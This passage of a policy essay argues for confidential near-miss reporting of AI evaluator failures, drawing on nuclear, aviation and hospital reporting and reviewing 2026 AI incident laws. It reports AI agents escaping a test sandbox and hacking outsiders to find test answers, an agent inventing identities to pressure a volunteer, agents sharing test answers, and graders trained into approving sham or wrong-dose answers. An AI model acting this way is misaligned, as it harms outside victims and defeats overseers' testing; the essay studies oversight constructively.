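If some harms are worse than others, each term can also be multiplied by the size of the harm.

The NRC's list of significant precursors contains seven events between June 1985 and February 2002, each with a probability of core damage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. These probabilities add up to 0.031, or roughly a 3 per cent chance of core damage across the seven events. The worst event, a loss of cooling water at the Davis-Besse plant in 1985, added as much to that total as 10,000 events at the programme's lowest threshold would have.

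The same sum shows the mistake made at Texas City. Suppose an organisation that tests AI models records 1,000 clerical slips in a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to harm. It also records 4 cases in which a grader passed a dangerous output and somebody noticed by luck, each with a 1 in 20 chance. The expected harm is 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. The next year, the slips halve and the serious cases double. Recorded events fall from 1,004 to 508, but the expected harm rises to about 0.41.

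For AI, the probabilities are hard to find. Nuclear engineers know which pumps and valves stand between an event and a damaged core, and they have decades of failure records. Even so, most of the NRC's plant models leave out fires or floods inside the plant. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system comes to hurt people. Investigators can still make a rough estimate by listing the safeguards that remained and estimating how often each would fail. In the first section's example, an engineer happened to notice a medical model's wrong doses the evening before release. If engineers try out one release in five this way, the model had a 0.8 chance of going out with the error. If the pharmacists using it would then miss the error half the time, the chance of harm was about 0.4. Even if that figure is wrong by a factor of two, as it easily could be, the event matters more than thousands of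 clerical slips.

Multiplying failure rates like this is safe only when the safeguards fail for different reasons. Two graders that each miss 10 per cent of bad outputs would together miss 1 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated, but they may miss the same 10 per cent if both learned from the same raters.

AI also lacks the steady supply of reports that the NRC works from. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but defines them mainly by harm that has occurred. California's law on advanced models also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

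### What a record without harm proves

Developers often point out that a model or an evaluator has caused no known harm. How much this proves depends on the number of chances for harm to appear. If each case has a probability *p* of harm and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

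$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a developer follows up 300 conversations and finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 10,000 harmful conversations in every million. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs 30,000 clean cases. The rule also applies to time, so a refinery that has gone ten years without an explosion could still have an underlying rate of three per decade. The Baker Panel warned that time without an accident can also make people complacent, which raises the risk in later years.

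A clean record can be strong evidence, though. The seven significant precursors from 1985 to 2002 occurred at a rate of one every two to three years, and the NRC's 2024 list contains none after February 2002. At the old rate, the expected number over those 22 years was about nine, and the chance of having none was about 1 in 10,000. Some of the change may come from revisions to the NRC's models and screening rules, but it is hard to believe that nothing improved. The lack of precursors is informative because plants had to report and analysts outside the plants kept looking.

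The rule assumes that someone would notice a harm if it occurred. If people notice only one harm in ten, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*. For faults that users seldom recognise, such as the invented building codes, a month without complaints is weak evidence that they are rare.

The rule also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and training can quickly make that assumption false. Before training, a reviewer who read 150 of the home-repair model's answers would have had a 5 per cent chance of finding no shams. A reviewer who found none could have correctly concluded that the rate of shams was probably no higher than 2 per cent, but after heavy training the rate was 69 per cent.

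### When fewer near misses mean more harm

Near misses are more common than harms, so counting them might help an organisation avoid the problem of small numbers. Every bad output that a rater catches is a near miss, so the count depends on the rater as well as on the model.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 bad outputs a month. A sound rater catches 90 per cent of them, so he logs 900 near misses and lets 100 through. If he is then captured and catches only 60 per cent, he logs 600 near misses and lets 400 through. Recorded near misses fall by a third, while the number of bad outputs that reach users quadruples.

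A manager who sees only the log cannot tell this from two other changes that would produce the same figure:

| What happened | Bad outputs | Share caught | Catches logged | Near misses on record | Bad outputs that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 90% | All | 900 | 100 |
| The model improved | 667 | 90% | All | 600 | 67 |
| The rater stopped writing up some catches | 1,000 | 90% | Two-thirds | 600 | 100 |
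| The rater was captured | 1,000 | 60% | All | 600 | 400 |

A rise in logged near misses is just as ambiguous. If the rater became more careful and caught 95 per cent, he would log 950 near misses and halve the number that escaped, from 100 to 50. An organisation that punished high counts would penalise him for this improvement.

When the rater logs everything he catches, the relation between the log and the harm is simple. With *L* near misses on record and a catch rate *c*, the number that escape is

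$$E = L \times \frac{1-c}{c}$$

At a catch rate of 90 per cent, 900 near misses imply 100 escapes. If near misses then fall to 600, a manager who assumes that the rate is still 90 per cent will infer 67 escapes and report an improvement of a third. If the rate has actually fallen to 60 per cent, the same formula gives 400 escapes. The frequency-times-probability estimate also fails if its probabilities are out of date. Capture changes the chance that a bad output ends in harm, and people tend to calculate that chance once and not update it.

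So the count means little without a separate measure of the catch rate, such as from test cases with known answers or an independent repeat of some of the rater's verdicts. A small test can detect a change this big. Suppose the rater judges 20 outputs known to be bad, without knowing that they are test cases, and the organisation investigates if he catches 14 or fewer. A rater who catches 90 per cent of bad outputs would score that low about 1 time in 100, and one who catches 60 per cent would do so about 87 times in 100. Detecting smaller changes takes many more cases.

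Developers have to measure the catch rate on the kinds of bad output the model produces now. The home-repair grader marked down every vague answer and approved every sham. If both kinds count as bad, it caught 96 per cent of bad answers before training, because nearly all of them were vague. It caught 30 per cent after medium training and about 1 per cent after heavy training. A developer that kept testing it on bad answers collected before training would still have measured 96 per cent.

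Near-miss reports can be valuable even when counting them isn't useful. Hopkins describes an Australian gas plant at Longford where equipment became unusually cold some time before an explosion. This was a warning, but such events are too odd and rare to plot on a chart. Somebody has to hear about them, understand them and act. That did not happen at Longford, or with the close encounters recorded near Washington's airport before the collision of January 2025. A report that a grader has begun to approve citations nobody can find would be the same kind of warning. It would show the developer which bad answers to add to the next test, provided that the person who noticed the problem was willing to report it.

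## Setting up a confidential reporting channel: how aviation does it

American pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics send about 100,000 reports a year to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. The reports cover things that went wrong or nearly did, and many describe the reporter's own mistakes. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, railways, medicine and firefighting have since borrowed the model.

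### A warning that stayed inside one airline

In October 1974 a controller cleared a United Airlines flight for its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and the captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. The chart allowed that altitude only closer to the airport, and the minimum where they were flying was 3,400 feet. The crew landed safely and discovered the mistake when they went over the approach. United had started a scheme that year that let pilots report such events without giving their names. The crew used it, and United sent its own pilots a reminder. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board.

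According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing United's information to other airlines. But sharing it might not have been enough. United had asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and because they all read it correctly, the company saw no need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. The FAA also knew of the problem in general terms, since TWA had complained in 1970 that pilots could misread clearances that gave no altitude. Several reports from different airlines would have been harder to dismiss as one crew's mistake than a single report, but witnesses at the accident inquiry said that pilots and controllers kept such events to themselves for fear of punishment.

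The FAA responded in May 1975 with a programme of its own. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (FAA, 1975) promised that if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the agency would discipline none of those involved, except for recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes and accidents. Reporters had to request anonymity, which the FAA would grant as far as the law allowed. Writing in the mid-1990s as director of the programme's successor, William Reynard recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation had misgivings about sending confessions to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA to redesign the programme and take over the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber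 and colleagues, 1976).

### From the report to the repair

Koteskey's *ASRS Reporting* follows one case through the system. A pilot noticed that an area of concrete beside runway 25L at Los Angeles International Airport looked like a taxiway but led nowhere, so a crew might turn off the runway there by mistake.

To report something like this, a pilot fills in a form. It has a strip at the top for the pilot's name and contact details, then questions about the aircraft, the weather and the place, and space to describe what happened. NASA stamps the date and time on the form and checks whether it concerns a crime or an accident, because it must pass those reports on with the name attached. Two analysts read every report within five working days. NASA recruits retired controllers and mechanics and active or retired pilots for its professional staff, and does not let its analysts hold a continuing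 job with the FAA or an airline.

If the account is unclear, an analyst can telephone the reporter. NASA then sends the stamped strip back as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analysts delete the names of people and companies and any other detail that could identify someone. NASA eventually destroys the original report.

When analysts see a hazard, they alert whoever can remove it, with a bulletin if the matter is urgent and a "for your information" notice if it is less so. NASA's notice about the false taxiway went to the manager of the Los Angeles airport on 19 January 2023. The airport replied that the concrete was part of a tunnel and had to stay, and that it had already painted the area green with a yellow X. These markings met the standards, but the airport accepted that crews might not make them out in bad weather, and promised to enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway. Someone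 who had to find the way off that runway had noticed a problem that an inspector checking the markings against the standards would have missed.

Analysts choose some reports for fuller study and record what contributed to the event and what stopped it from becoming an accident. A second analyst checks their work, and the result goes into a database that anyone can search. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20 per cent of reports get that far. NASA also prints instructive accounts in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*. In one, a pilot who had become severely disoriented described being tempted to disbelieve the instrument that showed the aircraft's tilt, and how trusting it made recovery possible.

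By April 2026, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. ASRS cannot require anyone to act on an alert, but recipients often do. In its first quarter of operation, in 1976, Billings and colleagues counted 130 alerts and 108 replies, and in 70 of those cases someone was taking action.

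### Reasons for the design

A legal duty to report would probably bring in more reports, but Reynard objects that people who have to report tend to do so superficially, whereas volunteers write because they want someone to pursue the problem. Reporters admitted human error in more than 70 per cent of the first 297,000 reports. A legal duty does not guarantee reports either. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified 15 harmful events that hospitals had recorded internally and had to report to outside authorities. The hospitals had reported only 5 of them.

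ASRS is confidential rather than anonymous, so the receiver learns the reporter's name and promises not to reveal it. An anonymous report protects its author even if the receiver is careless or dishonest. But nobody can ask the author questions, and a pilot who reports anonymously has no receipt to prove to the FAA that she reported in time. Reynard adds that follow-up telephone calls also help reporters understand what happened.

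NASA's procedure has most of the benefits of both methods. Analysts can ask the reporter questions while they still have the strip, and once they return it, NASA can no longer tell who wrote the report. But this also means that nobody can ask the reporter a new question a year later. Analysts also delete company names, so readers of the public database cannot tell which airline has the most trouble.

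NASA was a sensible choice to receive the reports because it could not fine pilots or suspend their licences, and its researchers wanted the accounts for their own work on human error. The FAA acknowledged that its enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the programme (quoted in Wiles, *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA has never breached the confidentiality of a report.

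ASRS is not fully independent, however, because the FAA funds it and many of its alerts concern the FAA's own air traffic procedures and equipment. An advisory committee with members from across aviation offers some protection, since airlines and pilots would notice if ASRS stopped reporting problems with the FAA.

### What the immunity covers

A reporter can receive two kinds of immunity. Under use immunity, the authorities may not use the report against its author. Under transactional immunity, they will not punish the reporter for the event, even if they learn of it another way.

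ASRS gives use immunity to everyone whose report does not concern a crime or an accident, and an FAA regulation has guaranteed it since 1979. Transactional immunity is narrower. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will impose no civil penalty and suspend no certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an FAA action under section 44709 of the aviation statute that discloses a lack of qualification or competence.
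- No FAA enforcement action has found that the person violated aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that he or she completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude on 1 March without noticing, and an FAA inspector calls her about it on 20 March. If she had no way of knowing earlier, she has until 30 March to report it. If she does, the FAA can still record a violation but cannot fine her or suspend her licence for it. The finding stays on her record, so this waiver will not protect her from a penalty for another violation in the next five years, however many reports she files. A pilot who broke the rule on purpose gets no waiver, although the FAA still may not use his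 report as evidence.

The FAA added the wording about awareness in 2011. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that inspectors often called several weeks after a flight, when it was too late for a pilot who had noticed nothing to report. Many officials had granted the waiver in such cases anyway. The waiver does not apply to air traffic controllers who are covered by a separate programme.

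Because ASRS excludes accidents, it is mainly a channel for near misses. NASA could hardly promise to withhold evidence about a crash from investigators, so it sends accident reports, with names attached, to the federal accident investigators and the FAA. It also sends reports of crimes, with names attached, to the Justice Department and the FAA.

Reynard considers use immunity essential but thinks a system could succeed without transactional immunity. ASRS began in 1976 with a broader waiver, which the FAA narrowed in July 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters needed a waiver. Reynard believes the broad version would eventually have destroyed both the waiver and the programme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. The history partly supports him, since the number of reports kept growing under the narrower waiver, whereas the FAA's generous offer of 1975 had not overcome people's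 distrust.

### What the reports cannot measure

Reports to ASRS are voluntary, so nobody can calculate from them how often something happens. A rise in reports may mean more danger, but it may equally mean more traffic or more trust in the system. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Over that time flights increased, more people learned about the system, and filing a report became easier, so the 22-fold rise doesn't mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. Reports also fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded aircraft.

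The mix of reports can mislead as much as their number. The waiver gives pilots a reason to report a violation that a controller may have seen, but no similar reason to report that they were tired. Suppose that in a year pilots make 1,000 altitude errors and report 30 per cent of them, and make 3,000 flights while dangerously tired and report 5 per cent of those. The database will contain 300 altitude errors and 150 tired flights, so altitude errors will look twice as common as tired flights when they are actually a third as common.

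NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that the agency does not verify the reports. Its analysts may not contact other people to check a story, and doing so could reveal who told it. A report is therefore most useful when others can check the hazard without knowing who reported it, as the airport could by looking at its own concrete. Charles Billings, who co-wrote the first account of ASRS's results, thought the system's value lay in careful study of the narratives and "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events".

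### How much hospitals fail to report

Under-reporting is easier to measure in hospitals because patients leave medical records. Reviewers search a sample of records for signs that treatment harmed the patient, then check whether the hospital's reporting system contains the event. HHS OIG did this for patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2008. All of the hospitals had reporting systems, but HHS OIG's 2012 report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that these systems had captured 14 per cent of the harmful events.

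Hospital administrators attributed most of the gap to staff not thinking the events reportable, which accounted for 61 per cent of all events. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not this time. The administrators may have preferred to say that staff were confused about what to report because it is more embarrassing to admit that staff were afraid to report.

HHS OIG's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, again attributed many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm. It examined patients discharged in 2018 and counted an event as captured if any surveillance system had found it, so its figures don't show whether staff now report more. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals most often captured events through record reviews and real-time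 monitoring. They were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm, which weakens the hope that staff at least report the most serious events.

Studies elsewhere have found even lower figures. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, which found that voluntary reports catch about 4 per cent of the events that reviewers find by searching records for warning signs. *Registration of catheter-related complications in adverse events reporting systems* found that six Dutch hospitals registered less than a quarter of such complications. But it mentions that a nationwide Dutch register of surgical complications, which is part of surgeons' daily routine, captures a far larger share.

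| Where | How the event could be caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, patients discharged in 2008 | Incident reports | 14% |
| US hospitals, patients discharged in 2018 | Incident reports, record reviews or monitoring | 35% (a further 16% unclear) |
| Hospitals in the 2016 review | Voluntary reports | About 4% |
| A large English hospital | Routine incident reports | 5% |
| Dutch surgery, nationwide | Registration as part of daily work | 85% of serious events |

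### Does reporting prevent accidents?

NASA calls the number of accidents that ASRS has prevented "unknowable". Reynard agrees that nobody can document an event that did not happen, but he thinks it reasonable to believe that the system has saved lives. The case for this rests largely on changes in aviation safety. NASA credits ASRS with contributing considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight, and with helping to originate on-board collision warnings. This is NASA's assessment of its own work, and ASRS was not the only influence on these changes. A falling accident rate would not prove that ASRS saved lives either, because aircraft, instruments and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

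Railways offer a somewhat better test. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) tried a similar system at four railroads, and derailments fell by about 15 per cent at one of them, according to Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads*. All nine aspects of safety culture in the study also improved. But alongside the reporting channel, teams of workers, managers and FRA officials looked for root causes, the railroads made changes, and employees heard about the results. The fall in derailments may be due to all of these measures together, or to something else that changed at that railroad during those years.

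A reporting channel cannot prevent much if nobody acts on the reports, as happened before the 2025 Washington collision. A 2012 HHS OIG study found that hospitals investigated 28 of 40 reported events and changed a policy after only 5.

There is good evidence that reports expose particular hazards and that people often fix them, but only weak evidence that reporting by itself lowers accident rates. The low cost of reporting makes this uncertainty easier to accept. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* cites an estimate that ASRS once spent about $3 million a year on some 30,000 reports, or $100 each. Preventing a single airliner crash would save enough to pay for many years of reporting.

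### What a channel needs

People report an event only if they notice it, expect to gain something by telling, and trust whoever receives the report. The hospital figures suggest that recognition can be a larger problem than trust, which designers of reporting systems tend to concentrate on. Even if all staff had felt completely safe, the share of harmful events captured in 2008 could have risen only from 14 to about 39 per cent, because staff did not regard the other 61 per cent as reportable. Recognition is easier for pilots, who can compare the altimeter with the altitude the controller assigned. Where people lack such a clear standard, a list of reportable events with examples, such as the one HHS OIG recommended for hospitals, would help. Making the report part of ordinary work, as Dutch surgeons do, may help even more.

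The waiver gives pilots an obvious reason to report, but Reynard also worried about reporters who never heard back, and he expected most people to stop reporting if they saw no results. In his time, ASRS answered within days with the stamped strip, a letter of thanks, two blank forms, the latest newsletter and sometimes a short personal note from the analyst.

A reporting channel can keep people's trust more easily if it holds little information that could identify them. NASA returns the identification strip and destroys the original report, so a later director, a hacker or a court could not get from its files the name of a pilot who reported years ago.

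## Who would report a captured AI evaluator, and to whom

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows what to report and where to send it. Somebody who notices that an AI evaluator has gone wrong might write a report like this invented one:

> I am a pharmacist. A staffing firm hired me to re-check medical answers that other raters have approved, and an AI developer uses the ratings for training. Between 2 and 13 November I re-checked 60 approved answers, and 14 of them gave a wrong dose. In September I found 2 in 60. Most of the 14 cite a dosing guideline that does not exist. The raters' instructions reward citations and leave no time to look them up, and the average rating has risen since September. On 16 November I told my team leader, who asked me to record the 14 as "differences of style". The next model starts training on these ratings on 7 December. I know of no patient who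 has taken a wrong dose. I have kept the item numbers but no copies of the answers.

The report gives counts that others can check and a deadline for action. It contains two complaints, that the raters now approve wrong answers and that a superior has asked the reviewer to soften a finding. In December 2026 the reviewer would struggle to find anyone whose job is to receive either complaint.

### The duties and channels in late 2026

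Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries. Their framework, which the research institute RAND hosts, compares systems by such features as who reports, how close an event must come to harm, whether the law compels a report and who learns the reporter's name. The main channels for AI differ widely on these points:

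| Channel and status | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Confidentiality | Immunity | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice (in force; fines possible since August 2026) | Providers of the most capable models | Serious harm or a cybersecurity breach | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Officials must protect confidential information | None, but a report is no admission of wrongdoing | Only as background to a serious incident |
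| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models; the public may | Death, injury or catastrophe, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Exempt from public-records requests | None | Only the deception trigger |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models; the public may | Much the same as California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Public summaries contain only anonymised totals | None | Only the deception trigger |
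| California's whistleblower protection (in force) | Employees | A violation of law or, for some staff, a catastrophic danger | None | Anonymous internal channel at large developers | Protection from retaliation | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic or the conduct unlawful |
| FLARE-AI (demonstration since July 2026) | Anyone | Any flaw or incident in a general-purpose AI system | None | The reporter chooses the recipients | None | Yes |
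| SAFE (draft published in August 2026) | Member organisations | Mostly security events | Four business days for the first report | First report is confidential | None | Some |

Under Article 55 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024), companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report any serious incident to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in draft guidance by the European Commission (2025), covers an event that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several listed harms. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the code gives them five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. act legal's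 *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds a two-day limit for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also lists what a report must contain, and near misses appear in that list only as data connected with a serious incident.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is the deception trigger mentioned earlier. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* offers a confidential portal that members of the public can also use.

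New York will require faster reports from January. Developers will have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or have enough facts to believe one has, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, members of the public will be able to report incidents, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

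Researchers and technology companies have proposed broader channels. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that each required different information and that few passed reports on. A researcher warning a dozen developers about the same flaw could spend a day or more on forms. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre's website, FLARE-AI, turns as few as six answers into one report for every organisation the flaw affects. When it opened, it could deliver reports to only a few of those organisations.

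The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the most direct attempt to copy aviation's confidential reporting system. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a draft for public comment and favours learning over blame. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report an AI system that enters somebody else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects it is not authorised to do so. They would publish a factual account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance that drafted SAFE.

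Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Where the pharmacist's report would go

Article 55 would not require anyone to report the pharmacist's first complaint, that raters now approve wrong doses, because no patient has been harmed. The duty to report also begins only once a company has put a model on the market, as The Next Web points out, and her warning concerns a model that has not begun training. If the model later injured a patient, the developer would have up to fifteen days to report the injury, and her 14 wrong doses might appear in the file as data on near misses.

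California's incident rules don't help her either, for a similar reason. She could submit her complaint through the state's portal, but wrong doses count as a critical safety incident only if they contribute to something far worse, and the state is not required to review reports from the public.

The whistleblower rules don't help her either. California protects any employee who reports a violation of law. SB 53 extended this protection to dangers that break no law, but only for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and only if the danger is catastrophic. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a single incident would have to put more than 50 people at risk, so a model that poisoned hundreds of patients one at a time might not qualify. The law also leaves out contractors such as the pharmacist.

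FLARE-AI would accept a report of wrong doses if the current model already gives them. But the report would naturally go to the developer, and hardly anyone outside the rating project could have written her report. SAFE would probably reject it because nobody has broken into anything, and only a member organisation could submit it.

Her second complaint, about the request to soften a finding, has a somewhat better chance in California. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and it bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about such risk. The testing firm in the first section reclassified five successful attacks after the developer objected. If the developer published the lower count as evidence that its model posed no catastrophic risk, an employee who reasonably believed this was misleading could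 tell the Attorney General, and the law would forbid the developer to retaliate.

Even this route is narrow. The developer could answer that it acted in good faith, which the law accepts as a defence if the statement was also reasonable. Its engineers' objections to two of the five attacks had some merit. The people most likely to know about the pressure work for the testing firm, and the Institute for Law & AI finds that SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation. The developer could hire another firm. The rule would also usually not cover a softened finding about wrong doses, rather than about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

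The European Commission has a confidential Whistleblower Tool for people who work in technology, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). The tool takes reports of illegal conduct, so the pharmacist would first have to work out which law her team leader had broken.

A law could close most of this gap by adding two more reporting triggers. A developer would have to report if an independent check found an evaluator's false approval rate well above the figure the developer relied on, or if anybody asked an evaluator to change a finding for a reason other than a factual error. The second trigger needs that exception because developers correct real mistakes in draft findings. New York might not need a new statute, since its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation. California reviews SB 53's definitions annually, but the review covers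 which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as an incident.

### Whether to punish a company that discloses

In July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack with their safety filters off when the models got out of the test environment and went looking for the answers to the test. On 31 July Anthropic said its models had hacked three other organisations during testing.

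The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a near miss in its own work. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AI agents had open internet access. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It admitted that nobody had watched the runs live and that some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution.

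Some agents in the 2026 incidents also exchanged test answers or other help on a public website, so test scores no longer reliably measure what a model can do by itself.

California's reporting law applied to none of the company incidents that had become public by early September, according to the news site Mission Local. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". The state's Attorney General announced an investigation anyway. The EU's AI Office considered the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked them for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

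On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

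Supporters of enforcement can point to how much the companies controlled what the public learned. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack. But Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities weeks earlier, and that they agreed not to judge how well the company had responded. In a separate case, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused website, and the company's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything. A regulator that can impose fines can demand the records from the missing weeks. Enforcement also seems fair because a company whose model breaks into a stranger's computers does not share the stranger's danger, unlike a pilot, whose mistakes endanger everyone on board.

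The case against punishment is that the Commission's first targets would be two companies that came forward. KQED noted in July that no other leading developer had disclosed a similar escape, though others may have had one. If only companies that disclose escapes are investigated, a cautious lawyer will advise against disclosure. Worse, a company can keep fewer records and run fewer checks so that it has nothing to disclose. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely combine learning with accountability, because people will not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them for what they describe.

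Events so far do not settle the dispute. OpenAI confirmed the website takeover in September, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine it, so the threat of fines does not stop every disclosure. But outsiders had already found the evidence by then.

The chance that outsiders will find out matters a great deal here. Suppose a company that cares only about money expects a fine *F* if it discloses a failure. If it stays silent, somebody else discovers the failure with probability *q*, and the company then pays *F* plus an extra penalty *C* for concealment. It will disclose if

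$$F < q\,(F + C) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad C > F\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

When a model hacks another company, the victim may well notice. If the chance of discovery, *q*, is 0.8, disclosure becomes cheaper than concealment once the extra penalty for concealment exceeds a quarter of *F*, the fine for the failure itself. Hardly anyone outside can see a rater approve wrong doses, so *q* might be only 0.02, and the extra penalty would have to exceed 49 times *F*. EU fines generally stop at 3 per cent of yearly sales, so no regulator could threaten that much unless *F* were tiny. If *F* is zero, even a small penalty for concealment makes disclosure cheaper.

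These figures are invented, but they support fines for attacks on outsiders and waiving penalties for evaluator errors that have hurt nobody and are reported promptly. The waiver should exclude deliberate acts, as aviation's does. It would cover the raters who were fooled by fake citations but not the team leader who tried to relabel the errors.

A reader commenting on *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay by Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, objects that a waiver for AI companies would be hard to sell to voters. The reader adds that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without the pilot's help, while the public learns about an AI model's misbehaviour only if the company chooses to disclose it. But aviation's waiver protects individuals, such as pilots and mechanics. A similar waiver for AI could protect the person who reports and still leave the company open to a fine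 for harm it caused.

Accascina is concerned about who receives the reports. He once flew through the edge of restricted airspace after another radio call blocked part of an instruction, and he reported it because the report went to NASA, which had no power to punish him and nothing to sell. The SAFE draft has no such recipient. SAFE's member organisations would run it, with governments as observers. Accascina would keep individual reports confidential and publish the lessons, with narrow exceptions that the company concerned could not decide alone.

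### The rater who does not know

Even an ideal recipient with a generous waiver would get few reports from raters whom a model has misled. Pilots usually find out about their errors, if only in a conversation after landing. A rater who approves an invented dosing guideline thinks the answer is right and will not ordinarily learn otherwise on the job.

The captured rater in an earlier example approves 400 bad outputs a month. If he later doubts 1 in 100 of them and reports half of those doubts, the channel receives two reports a month. Even if he trusted the channel completely and reported every doubt, it would receive only four. A second reviewer who re-checks 5 per cent of his approvals will see about 20 of the 400, and if she recognises 80 per cent of the errors, she will find about 16. A model grader is an even worse source of reports, since it applies the same mistaken standard every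 time and nobody expects it to file them.

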